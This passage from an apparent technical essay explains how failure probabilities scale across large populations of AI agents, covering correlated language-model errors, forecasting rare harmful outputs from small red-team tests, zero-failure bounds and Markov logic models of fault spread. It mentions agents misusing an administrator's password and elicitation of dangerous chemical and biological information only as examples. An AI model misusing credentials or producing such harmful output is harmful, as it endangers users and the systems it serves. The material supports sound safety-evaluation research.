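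Some limits hold however the failures are related. If each of n agents fails with probability p, the probability that at least one fails lies between p and np. For 10,000 agents in this example, that is anywhere from 0.0001 to 1, so the per-agent probability barely constrains it. But the probability that more than half fail is always below 2p, because otherwise the expected number of failures would exceed np. So if the per-agent probability stays at 0.0001 as the population grows, the probability of a majority failure stays below 0.0002.

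### De Finetti's theorem

We can describe all four populations by drawing one failure rate θ for all agents, then letting each agent fail independently at that rate. With independent agents, θ is always 0.0001. With one shared cause, θ is 1 on one day in 10,000 and 0 on all other days.

Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of true-or-false variables has a description of this kind. The probability that k particular agents fail and n − k others do not is the average of θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over some distribution of θ, and that distribution is the same for every n.

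To see why, imagine a population of N agents in which K fail. Because the agents are exchangeable, every set of K agents is equally likely to be the set that fails. Observing n agents is then like drawing n balls without replacement from an urn of N balls, K of them red. If N is much larger than n, the draws hardly change the proportion of red balls, so they are almost independent, each with failure probability K/N. As N grows, K/N converges to θ.

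The theorem is the simplest case of Jaeger and Schulte's recipe for projective models. The number U that the whole population shares determines θ, and each agent's own number U_A determines whether that agent fails. (The network that is either complete or empty has the same structure, with links in place of agents.)

The theorem has three consequences for whole-population probabilities in a projective model:

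- The covariance between two agents' failures equals the variance of θ, which cannot be negative. One agent's failure can therefore never make another's less likely.
- For a given per-agent probability, "at least one fails" is most probable when θ does not vary, which means that the agents are independent. Assuming independence is therefore the cautious choice for this event.
- As n grows, the probability that at least one agent fails approaches the probability that θ is above 0. The probability that more than half fail approaches the probability that θ is above 1/2, unless θ can equal exactly 1/2. Neither limit can be worked out from the average of θ, which is all that the per-agent probability gives.

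The theorem requires a sequence that can continue forever. Suppose exactly one of 10,000 agents, chosen at random, receives an administrator's password and misuses it. The agents are exchangeable and each fails with probability 0.0001, but at least one is certain to fail. No distribution of θ produces this, because one agent's failure means no other agent fails. The model isn't projective either, since each agent's failure probability is 1/n, which changes with the number of agents n.

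The agents are dependent because they share θ. If each agent instead drew its own rate from Beta(1, 9999), the probability of at least one failure among 10,000 would return to 0.632.

### How correlated are the errors of language models?

Agents often run on the same language model, or on models trained on similar text, so their failure rates may well rise and fall together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied models that never communicate and measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford University's Helm leaderboard.

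On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, it was 42% compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and more accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants, so each firm rejects an applicant with probability 0.75. If 20 firms decided independently, all 20 would reject 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of the applicants. When the firms used different language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, so not all of the gap is due to error. But the gap shows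 how far a whole-population probability can be from the value calculated by assuming independence when the per-firm probability is fixed.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data from both leaderboards and found that the size of the correlation depends on the baseline. Models might fail together because some questions are hard. When the researchers let difficulty vary by question, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative.

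But the difficulty estimates come from the same models' answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models no longer appeared correlated, because any question they all got wrong counted as hard. The correlation returned as they added models from other developers. Jo and colleagues also prove that the models in any finite group are independent given some set of hidden factors. This resembles de Finetti's theorem, except that each model can have its own failure rate.

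The probability that most agents fail depends on how high θ is, not on whether a hard question or a shared flaw made it high. The cause does matter for the remedy, because replacing some agents with a different model can help against a flaw in one model, but not against a question that is hard for all the models.

Copies of a single model come closest to the populations in the table above. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models 529 questions, each requiring an estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up, and collected 2.51 million answers before any copies communicated. For a fixed question and run, the errors of two copies were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.01 and 0.03. Across all the questions, the typical correlation was 0.91, because copies tended to miss a given question in the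 same direction and by a similar amount. This matches the structure in de Finetti's theorem, with the question determining the error that the copies share and the rest being independent noise.

The prompt was also a common cause of errors. Some models received different versions of it in different runs. Before Fortuna and Bertalanič accounted for this, the errors of copies in the same team had correlations of up to 0.65, even on a fixed question.

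A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of independent agents. If n agents have pairwise correlation ρ, they count as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.906, 30 copies count as 1.1 independent agents. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. Averaging would have reduced it by 74–79% if the copies' errors on each question had been independent and centred on zero.

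These models were fairly small (3 to 72 billion parameters), so the exact figures may not apply to the strongest ones. Other studies also found high correlations. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between separate runs of the same model, so ten copies are worth 1.4 independent forecasters. Using different models may not help much, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors.

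Correlated errors also limit what voting can achieve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

All these studies measure mistakes on questions with known answers, not safety failures such as leaking a password. They show that common causes are strong in language models, but they don't give the value of ρ for any particular safety failure.

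### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

The queries that users send to a model also form a population, like the agents. A test might cover a thousand queries, while a deployed model receives billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for extrapolating from the test to the deployment, even if the test contains no failures.

Their method relies on the elicitation probability of a query, which is the probability that the model's response to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A query that produces a refusal today might produce a harmful answer once in a thousand tries. The elicitation probability therefore contains information that a single response does not. The forecast has six steps:

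1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many responses or by computing the probability of a specific harmful response directly.
2. Convert each p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what fraction S of all queries would score above each of them. In a test of 999 queries, for example, this is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 2/1,000 for the next.
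4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score that one query in n should exceed: ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
6. Convert this score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

As an example with two points instead of ten, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.001 and one in 1,000 has one above 0.01. The scores are −1.93 and −1.53, so the score rises by about 0.41 with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The line then predicts scores of −1.12 for one query in 10,000 and −0.72 for one in 100,000, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 0.05 and 0.13.

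The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which log S is nearly linear at high scores.

The method was tested on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. It used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, forecast too low a value 72% of the time.

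They also forecast the probability that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, this is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which can be high even when every elicitation probability is low. With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 20), compared with 2.5 for the simpler method. With an error of that size, a developer can still distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk, but can't check whether a risk is below a precise limit.

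This calculation has no shared θ. Each query has its own elicitation probability, so if users choose their queries independently, the population behaves like the independent agents in the table. But a few rare queries may account for most of the risk, and a small test may include none of them. The calculation also omits common causes, such as a new trick for getting around a model's safeguards that spreads online and makes many queries more dangerous at once. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that adversaries may adapt.

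Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed where the forecast can go wrong even when the distribution stays the same. They divide its error into a random part, which usually makes the forecast too high, and two parts that depend on the model:

- **Curvature:** The true relation between log S and the score may be curved. If high scores are more common than the straight line implies, the forecast is too low.
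- **Missing kinds of query:** Some dangerous queries may be too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment. If one query in a hundred million is of this kind, a test of a million will probably contain none, while ten billion queries will contain about a hundred.

Schwarzer and Niekum then tested the method on toxic prompts from real users, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60. They propose training the model so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. In an experiment where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60.

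*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports more reliable forecasts, but in an easier setting. The researchers took 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each and randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 queries to the test and 70% to the simulated deployment. Almost every request therefore has paraphrases in both sets, so the test is unlikely to miss a whole kind of query. The deployment set was also only a little more than twice the size of the test set.

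Another approach, used in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), samples more heavily from inputs where failures are likely, then reweights the results to estimate the overall failure rate. Among models that were all more than 99.9% accurate, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4. One model failed on 0.0254% of inputs, which gives a 0.92 probability of at least one failure over 10,000 independent inputs.

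### When a test finds no failures

A pass-or-fail test gives no scores to extrapolate from. If none of k independent tests fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/k on the failure probability at 95% confidence. An agent with failure probability p passes all k tests with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k), which is close to 3/k because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for more than 30 patients. The exact formula is better for smaller numbers. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives bounds of 13.9% after 20 failure-free trials and 5.8% after 50.

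*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety tests of language models. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its failure probability is 0.57%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests with no harmful responses. A model that fails at a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure.

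A small upper bound on each agent's failure probability can still leave a large risk that at least one agent fails. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound is about 0.0003. If 10,000 independent agents each failed with that probability, the probability of at least one failure would be 0.95. To keep this risk below 1%, the per-agent probability must be at most about one in a million, which takes about 3 million tests without a failure to establish.

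The rule also assumes the tests are independent. Kaur points out that safety tests often contain groups of similar prompts, whose results tend to agree. If prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 153 independent ones. Correlation makes a clean result more likely at any given failure rate, and therefore weaker evidence of safety.

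Copies of one model raise the same problem. Suppose 30 copies attempt the same task and none fails. If their results are independent, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.095. If θ instead varies from task to task according to a Beta distribution, the bound rises to 0.21 when the correlation between copies is 0.1, and to 0.93 when it is 0.9. A single run without a failure gives a bound of 0.95, so at a correlation of 0.9 the other 29 runs add little information, and running more copies on the same task would hardly help. Engineers have to vary the task, the prompt and the day's software update between tests to learn about failures that depend on them.

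Kaur gives an example from the report on Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and found that four prompts produced at least one harmful response. The estimated share of such prompts is therefore 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. About half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts were harmful, so responses to the same prompt were not independent tests.

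## How probabilities drift with size in Markov logic

In an MLN, the probabilities often change with the number of agents even though the weights stay the same. The running example gives weight 1.5 to the rule "if x relies on y and y is faulty, then x is faulty" and weight −2 to Faulty(x). The probability that a given agent is faulty falls from 0.119 with one agent to 0.022 with five, 0.0017 with ten and 0.00001 with twenty. A modeller who added the rule to describe how faults spread would get a model in which large systems have almost no faults.

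### Why a fixed weight pushes harder in a larger domain

The drift comes from the number of groundings that involve one statement. Suppose A is faulty and all other agents are sound. The rule is then false for every agent that relies on A. If another agent B relies on A, the false grounding multiplies the probability of the world by e^(−1.5), or 0.223, compared with a world in which A is sound. If B doesn't rely on A, the probability doesn't change. On average over the two cases, B multiplies the odds of "only A is faulty" against "nobody is faulty" by (0.223 + 1)/2 = 0.612. Nineteen other agents multiply these odds by 0.612¹⁹, or about 0.00009.

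*Domain Aware Markov Logic Networks* (Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2018) explains the effect with a rule of the form "if P(x, y), then Q(x)". In the running example, this could be "if x relies on y, then x is faulty". If A is faulty, all n groundings with A in place of x are true. If A is sound, each y that A relies on makes one of them false. With a weight w and no other formulas, the odds that A is faulty are (2e^w/(1 + e^w))ⁿ. A weight of 0.1 barely raises the probability above 0.5 when n is 1, to 0.51, but raises it to 0.73 when n is 20 and 0.99 when n is 100.

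### A breach model that flips

Poole and colleagues studied the case in which one statement about the whole system depends on every member of a population. In the running example, their model has four formulas:

- Breach, with weight −2
- Breach ∧ Faulty(x), with weight 2
- Breach ∧ ¬Faulty(x), "there is a breach and x is sound", with weight −1
- Faulty(x), with weight b

Faulty agents therefore make a breach more likely and sound agents make it less likely. To find the probability of a breach, we add up the worlds with and without one:

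1. Without a breach, each agent contributes a factor of 1 if it is sound and e^b if it is faulty. The total over all worlds is (1 + e^b)ⁿ.
2. With a breach, each agent contributes e^(−1) if it is sound and e^(2+b) if it is faulty, and the breach itself contributes e^(−2). The total is e^(−2)(e^(−1) + e^(2+b))ⁿ.
3. The ratio of the second total to the first gives the odds of a breach. Its logarithm, the log-odds, is

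log-odds(Breach) = −2 + n ln[(e^(−1) + e^(2+b))/(1 + e^b)]

The log-odds change by the same amount with every added agent. They rise or fall depending on whether the fraction in square brackets is above or below 1. The fraction equals 1 when b is about −2.313. The table compares a value of b just below this point with one just above it.

| Agents | Breach, b = −2.34 | Breach, b = −2.27 | A given agent faulty, b = −2.34 | A given agent faulty, b = −2.27 |
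|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 0.122 | 0.155 | 0.164 |
| 20 | 0.091 | 0.182 | 0.140 | 0.200 |
| 50 | 0.059 | 0.321 | 0.122 | 0.280 |
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.623 | 0.104 | 0.456 |
| 200 | 0.006 | 0.953 | 0.091 | 0.647 |

With one agent, the two models give nearly the same breach probability, 0.118 and 0.122. Engineers would need about 90,000 test runs of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence. With 200 agents, a breach is very unlikely under one model and almost certain under the other.

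Poole and colleagues call the flip a phase transition, by analogy with physics. They place it at about 0.7 because their weight for faults is b + 3. They also show that some fault probabilities are impossible in a large population. Suppose a modeller wants each agent to be faulty with probability 0.3. If a breach is almost certain, this requires b = −3.85, but any b below −2.313 makes a breach almost impossible as n grows. If a breach is almost impossible, it requires b = −0.85, which makes a breach almost certain. So no fixed b gives a fault probability that tends to 0.3.

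### The same weights in a directed model

A directed model avoids this last problem, because the modeller sets the fault probability directly and it stays the same at every n. The probability of a breach still drifts. Poole and colleagues give an example with the same weights (−2, 2 and −1) and independent faults with probability 0.3. The probability of a breach is 0.18 with one agent, rises to a maximum of 0.26 at 18 agents, and then falls to about 0.13 at 200.

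If i of n agents are faulty, the log-odds of a breach are −2 + 2i − (n − i), so a breach is more likely than not when i is above (n + 2)/3. That threshold is 37% of the agents when n is 18 and approaches 33% as n grows. The falling threshold makes a breach more likely at first. But the faulty share averages 30% and varies less around that average as n grows. Eventually it almost never reaches 33%, so the probability of a breach tends to zero.

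A common shortcut replaces the number of faulty agents with its average. This gives log-odds of −2 − 0.1n, which fall from the start, so the shortcut misses the rise. In tests on 5, 10 and 15 agents, by contrast, the breach probability would rise each time, and engineers who extended that trend would overestimate the risk for thousands of agents.

### Models that agree on all the data

Formulas about two agents at once, such as Breach ∧ Faulty(x) ∧ Faulty(y), can add a term in n² to the log-odds. Poole and colleagues compare two possible fits of such a model to data from populations of up to 50, with log-odds of 0.01n² − n + 16 and −0.01n² − 0.2n + 8. The two probabilities never differ by more than 0.03 between n = 0 and n = 50, and both are close to zero at 50, so a modeller could not tell from the data that the first will rise again. It is back at 0.5 at n = 80 and almost 1 at n = 100,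 while the second stays near zero.

Simpler models have a similar weakness. Poole, Buchman and colleagues prove in *Aggregation and Population Growth* that the numbers used to code true and false alone determine how a rule's threshold changes with the population size n, whatever the data. Giving faulty and sound agents separate weights, as in the breach model, removes this dependence on coding. But determining both weights requires data from systems of different sizes, because if every observed system has ten agents, the number of sound agents is always ten minus the number of faulty ones.

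### Which probabilities go to extremes

Poole and colleagues prove three propositions about a single definite statement V, such as Breach or Faulty(A), in an MLN with finite weights:

1. If the number of groundings that depend on V does not change with n, the probability of V stays between c and 1 − c for some c above zero.
2. This holds whenever V shares no formula with a relation that has an extra variable ranging over the population.
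3. If V does share a formula with such a relation, and that relation appears nowhere else in the model, the probability of V either does not depend on n or tends to 0 or 1.

The first proposition holds because a fixed number of groundings with finite weights can change the probability of V by only a limited amount, whatever else is true in the world. The overall probability is an average over these possibilities, so it has the same limits.

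In the breach model, only three groundings involve Faulty(A), one for each formula that mentions faults. With b = −2.27, A is faulty with probability 0.094 if there is no breach and 0.675 if there is one, so its overall probability of being faulty always lies between these values. It can still drift widely within that range, and in the table it rises from 0.164 to 0.647.

The third proposition can rule out a model before anyone fits its weights. Poole and colleagues plotted the share of people aged between 25 and 45 in MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, against the number of films each person had rated. They would not expect this share to approach 0 or 1 among people who rate many films, or age to be unrelated to the number of ratings. But by the proposition, these are the only possible outcomes if the model's only formulas connect a person's age with the films that person rated, so the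 model needs a different structure.

Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019) corrected this classification in *Domain-Size Aware Markov Logic Networks* by proving that a probability can also tend to a constant strictly between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the weights.

A rule that pauses agents after a fault shows how this can happen. Suppose the only formula is "if x is faulty, then y is paused", applied to every pair of agents with weight 1. The probability that a given agent is faulty is 0.41 when it is alone and 0.249 when there are 20 agents, and it approaches 1/4 as the number of agents grows. In a large system, nearly all the probability belongs to two kinds of world: those where no agent is faulty and any number are paused, and those where every agent is paused and any number are faulty. With n agents, there are 2ⁿ worlds of each kind. A given agent is faulty in none of the first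 kind and half of the second, which averages to 1/4. Any other positive weight gives the same limit.

The exact weight may therefore have no effect on whether the limit is 0, 1 or something in between. A weight that engineers estimate carefully from 20 agents may hardly matter for 5,000. Mittal and colleagues address this by making the weights depend on domain size, a method discussed in a later section.

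### A tiny weight can reshape a large system

If every weight is zero, all worlds are equally probable. Koponen proves that, for a typical rule, even a very small positive weight changes this distribution greatly in large domains. For each domain size n there is a set of worlds whose probability, as n grows, tends to 1 under the weighted model and to 0 under the unweighted one.

For example, the rule "if x relies on y and y relies on z, then x relies on z" is false for about one in eight groups of three agents in a world chosen at random. If the rule has a weight of 0.01, each false grounding makes a world only 1% less probable. Yet with 5,000 agents, it is almost certain that the rule is false for less than 1.4% of groups.

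Koponen's proof counts worlds. There are 2^(n²) ways to assign the reliance links. A world with more than 0.69n²/w false groundings, where w is the weight, is more than 2^(n²) times less probable than a world that fully satisfies the rule. All the worlds with that many false groundings are therefore less probable together than a single world that fully satisfies the rule. There are at least roughly 2^(n²/4) worlds that do, so worlds with many false groundings have almost none of the total probability.

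The number of groundings grows with n³ and the bound only with n², so even with a tiny weight, the bound eventually becomes a small fraction of the groundings. With a weight of 0.01, the bound for 20 agents exceeds the total number of groundings and is therefore uninformative. It falls below one in eight groundings at about 555 agents.

The theorem holds under conditions that Koponen calls mild. The number of worlds that satisfy the rule must grow exponentially with n, which excludes a rule such as "no agent relies on any agent", because only one world satisfies it. The rule must also have more variables than any relation has places. The rule about faults and reliance has two variables, and Relies has two places, so this part of the theorem does not cover that rule.

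In *Exponential random graph models with soft clique constraints* (Tousinejad and Koponen, 2026), the rule discourages groups of r agents that are all linked to one another. If r is 3, these groups are triangles, and the agents in a large network almost certainly split into two sets of roughly equal size, with about half of the possible links between the sets and almost none within them. As the network grows, the probability that two given agents are linked therefore approaches 1/4 for every positive weight, compared with 1/2 if the weight is zero.

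### Why a penalty cannot keep every agent within a limit

Safety rules often limit what each agent may do. For example, engineers might want no agent to communicate with more than one other agent, so that a compromised agent can affect only its partner. In an MLN, they can write this as the rule "x does not have links to both y and z", where y and z are different agents. Each violation then lowers a world's probability.

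Koponen studies the general form of this rule, in which no object may have links to k − 1 others, where k is at least 3. A result by Richardson and Domingos implies that, for a fixed number of objects, the probability that the rule holds everywhere tends to 1 as the weight grows. But Koponen proves that for any fixed weight, however large, this probability tends to 0 as the number of objects grows.

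To see why, suppose the one-link limit has weight 4. An agent with two links makes two groundings false (one for each order of y and z), which lowers the probability of the network by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. With 20 agents, there are about 30 networks with exactly one such agent for every network that satisfies the limit. Together, they are about 1% as probable as the networks that satisfy it, so the limit holds for all 20 agents with probability 0.99.

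For every obedient network of 5,000 agents, there are about 173,000 networks with exactly one such agent. Each is still about 3,000 times less probable than an obedient network, but together they are about 58 times more probable than all the obedient ones. The probability that the rule holds everywhere is therefore below 0.02, even before counting networks with several violations.

The penalty for one extra link stays the same as the system grows. If a network is within the limit, adding a link makes at most four groundings false, whether there are 20 agents or 5,000. But the number of pairs that could receive the extra link grows roughly with n², from 190 to about 12.5 million.

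Koponen's proof uses a simpler count, based on taking an obedient network and giving one of its n objects too many links. This yields an upper bound proportional to 1/n, which proves the limit but is too loose to tell us much about realistic sizes. For k = 3 and a weight that halves a world's probability with each violation, the bound is 2⁷³⁶/n. The theorem therefore establishes the limiting probability, but finding how quickly the probability approaches it requires a direct count like the one above.

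Koponen shows that the limit is still 0 if we rewrite the rule so that each object counts as at most one violation, however many links it has. Tolerating a few violations probably doesn't help either, because Koponen expects, but has not proved, that the probability of at most some fixed number of violations also tends to 0.

A penalty weight calibrated on a small system can therefore fail to enforce a safety rule on a large one. Engineers might choose a weight at which 20 agents almost always obey the rule, but with 5,000 agents the same weight makes a violation almost certain. In the example, they would have to raise the weight from 4 to about 8.3 to keep the probability that all agents obey at 0.99. The probability that a given agent has two links also rises, from about 0.05% with 20 agents to about 1% with 5,000, because each agent has more potential partners.

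With a hard limit, where the software blocks any second link, worlds with violations have probability zero at every n. Training that makes agents reluctant to open a second link is closer to a penalty, although real agents may not follow this model. The theorem also covers only the probability that no agent breaks the rule, so a penalty may be enough if the system can tolerate violations by 1% of its agents.

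### When the weights still matter

Weights can still matter when n is large. Koponen analyses MLNs with a single property, such as Faulty(x), and no relations between agents. As n grows, the share of faulty agents almost certainly approaches one of a few values, which depend on the weights.

In one example, each ordered pair with one faulty and one sound agent has weight 2, each pair of sound agents has weight 1 and each pair of faulty agents has weight 0. (Koponen uses powers of 2 instead of e, which does not affect the limit.) If a share α of the agents is faulty, the exponent is n² times

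f(α) = 4α(1 − α) + (1 − α)²

This function is largest at α = 1/3. The number of ways to choose the faulty agents also affects the probability, but only by a factor of at most 2ⁿ, which becomes negligible because the exponent in the weight term grows with n². The share of faulty agents therefore approaches 1/3. With six agents, the probability that exactly two are faulty is already 0.82. If the weight for mixed pairs is 3 instead of 2, the share approaches 2/5. Doubling both weights does not change the limit, because only their ratio affects where f is largest.

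The function can have more than one maximum. If the model gives weight 1 to pairs that are both faulty or both sound, f is largest at 0 and at 1. With four agents, the probability that all or none are faulty is 0.93, and with five it is 0.98. In the limit, each of these two outcomes has probability 1/2. A given agent is faulty with probability 1/2 at every n, so the per-agent probability is stable but does not show that a large system fails all at once. Rules about five agents at a time can produce other splits. In one of Koponen's examples, the faulty share is close to either 21% or 79%, with equal probability.

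The results are more complicated when a relation is added. Tousinejad and Koponen (2026), in *Random coloured digraphs defined by a Markov logic network*, classify the MLNs with one property and one relation whose formulas each involve two variables. They study how the probabilities of statements about the whole system change as the number of agents grows. These statements are built from "every agent", "some agent" and logical connectives, such as "some agent is faulty". In some models, the probability of every such statement tends to 0 or 1. In others, it tends to 0, 1/2 or 1. In the rest, the probability of at least one statement has no limit.

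An arbitrarily small change in the weights can move a model from one of these classes to another. The table uses weights from their example, which differ by at most 0.01. The weights apply to ordered pairs of agents, whether or not the agents are linked.

| Both faulty | Both sound | One of each | Typical result with 20 agents | Typical result with 5,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 11 faulty | All faulty |
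| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 10 faulty | All faulty or all sound, with equal probability |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 11 faulty | About 170 sound, the rest faulty |

With 20 agents, the three models look almost the same, but they differ as the number of agents grows. In the first, every statement's probability tends to 0 or 1, while in the second, some tend to 1/2. In the third, some probabilities have no limit, and the number of sound agents grows so slowly that their share tends to zero. In the second model, the most likely outcome with up to about 200 agents is that half are faulty. Beyond that, the population leans increasingly toward either faulty or sound agents, a change that tests on up to 100 agents would not reveal.

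A modeller can find a model's class without simulation by calculating a quadratic function from the weights and finding where it is largest between 0 and 1. For the rule "if x relies on y and y is faulty, then x is faulty" on its own, the function is largest at both 0 and 1 for any positive weight. A large system then has either no faulty agents or only faulty ones, with probability 1/2 each. The weight of −2 for Faulty(x) shifts the probability towards no faults, which is why the fault probability at the start of this section fell so quickly. A small positive weight would have made every agent faulty instead.

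## Probabilities that settle down only in large populations

A probability converges if it approaches a fixed value, its limit probability, as the number of agents n grows. Convergence is weaker than projectivity because the probability may change every time an agent joins. But for any margin, however small, the probability stays within that margin of the limit once n is large enough. Koponen notes that this is enough for extrapolation between large domains, because the probability at one such size closely approximates the probabilities at all larger sizes.

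Convergence also applies to statements about the whole population, which projectivity leaves out.

### Statements about everyone

Suppose each pair of agents is linked with probability 1/2, independently of the other pairs, so that all networks of n agents are equally probable. With two agents, the probability that every agent has a link is 1/2. With three agents, every agent has a link in four of the eight possible networks, so the probability is again 1/2.

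In a population of n agents, a given agent has no link only if all n − 1 of its possible links are missing, which has probability 2^(−(n−1)). The probability that at least one agent has no link is at most n × 2^(−(n−1)). This bound shrinks toward 0 as n grows, from 0.02 for ten agents to 0.00004 for 20, so the probability that every agent has a link tends to 1. The table also gives the results when each link has a probability of 0.01.

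| Agents | Every agent has a link, link probability 0.5 | Every agent has a link, link probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.98 | below 0.001 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | below 0.001 |
| 500 | above 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 700 | above 0.99 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | above 0.99 | 0.96 |

Both columns tend to 1. Glebskii and colleagues proved in 1969, and Fagin independently in 1976, that if all worlds are equally probable, the probability of every first-order sentence tends to either 0 or 1 as the population grows. This is called the zero-one law. First-order sentences are statements built from relations between agents, the words "and", "or" and "not", and the phrases "every agent" and "some agent". The law also holds for random networks with any other fixed link probability, according to the overview in *Convergence Laws for Extensions of First-Order Logic with Averaging* (Adam-Day, Benedikt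 and Larrauri, 2025).

### Why "some" and "every" drop out

The usual proof removes the phrases "some agent" and "every agent", called quantifiers. It works because a large random network contains almost every small pattern. For any two agents, for example, there is almost certainly another agent linked to both, one linked only to the first, one linked only to the second and one linked to neither.

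With link probability 1/2, a third agent fits any given one of these patterns with probability 1/4, so the probability that none of the n − 2 candidates fits it is 0.75^(n−2). There are fewer than n² ordered pairs of agents, so the probability that some pair has no such third agent is at most n² × 0.75^(n−2), which is about 0.0025 for 50 agents. Weitkämper (2022), in *Probabilities of the third type*, uses the general bound n^r(1 − δ)^(n−r) for patterns that connect one further agent to r given ones, where δ is the probability that a candidate fits the pattern. For every r, this bound tends to 0 as n grows.

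The proof then simplifies statements one quantifier at a time:

1. Take the statement "A and B are linked, and some other agent is linked to both".
2. In almost every large network, the second half is true for all pairs, so we can drop it. That leaves "A and B are linked".
3. In a longer statement, start with the innermost quantifier and work outwards until none remain.

The result mentions only the agents that the original statement named, so we can calculate its probability from those agents alone. In the example, the limit is 1/2. The exact probability is 0.29 with five agents and 0.497 with 20. If the original statement named no agents, the result is either "true" or "false", so the original statement's probability tends to 1 or 0.

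### Directed models

In 1998 Jaeger proved that the probabilities of first-order statements converge in relational Bayesian networks whose combination functions are "exponentially convergent". Weitkämper explains that these functions approach a fixed value as they receive more inputs of a certain type, whatever the exact inputs are. Noisy-or is a typical example.

Suppose again that each agent is faulty with probability 0.119 and relies on each other agent with probability 0.5. The table shows the probability that a given agent is misled when each faulty agent it relies on has a 0.2 probability of misleading it, and when each has a 0.02 probability.

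| Agents | Misled, influence 0.2 | Misled, influence 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.997 | 0.45 |
| 5,000 | above 0.999 | 0.997 |

If the influence is ten times weaker, it takes about ten times as many agents to reach the same probability, but the limit is still 1.

In *An asymptotic analysis of probabilistic logic programming*, Weitkämper proved that every probabilistic logic program is asymptotically equivalent to a projective one. This means that the largest difference between the two programs' probabilities for any event tends to zero as n grows. This includes events about the whole population, such as "most agents are misled". The theorem also covers programs in which misled agents mislead others in turn, because Blass, Gurevich and Kozen showed in 1985 how to eliminate quantifiers from rules that apply repeatedly.

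In the example, the equivalent projective program makes every agent misled with probability 1 and no longer contains the influence of 0.2 or 0.02. Weitkämper shows that the probability attached to a rule has no effect on the limit whenever the rule's "if" part brings in agents that its "then" part does not mention. Engineers who measure that probability learn how quickly the danger grows, but not the level it approaches. The projective program is also inaccurate for small systems, since with 20 agents the true probability is 0.20 or 0.02, not 1.

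Other directed models let probabilities depend on shares of the population. Koponen (2020), in *Conditional probability logic, lifted Bayesian networks, and almost sure quantifier elimination*, proved that models with thresholds on these shares are also asymptotically equivalent to models without quantifiers, as long as no threshold equals one of finitely many critical values. The original zero-one law is a special case of this result.

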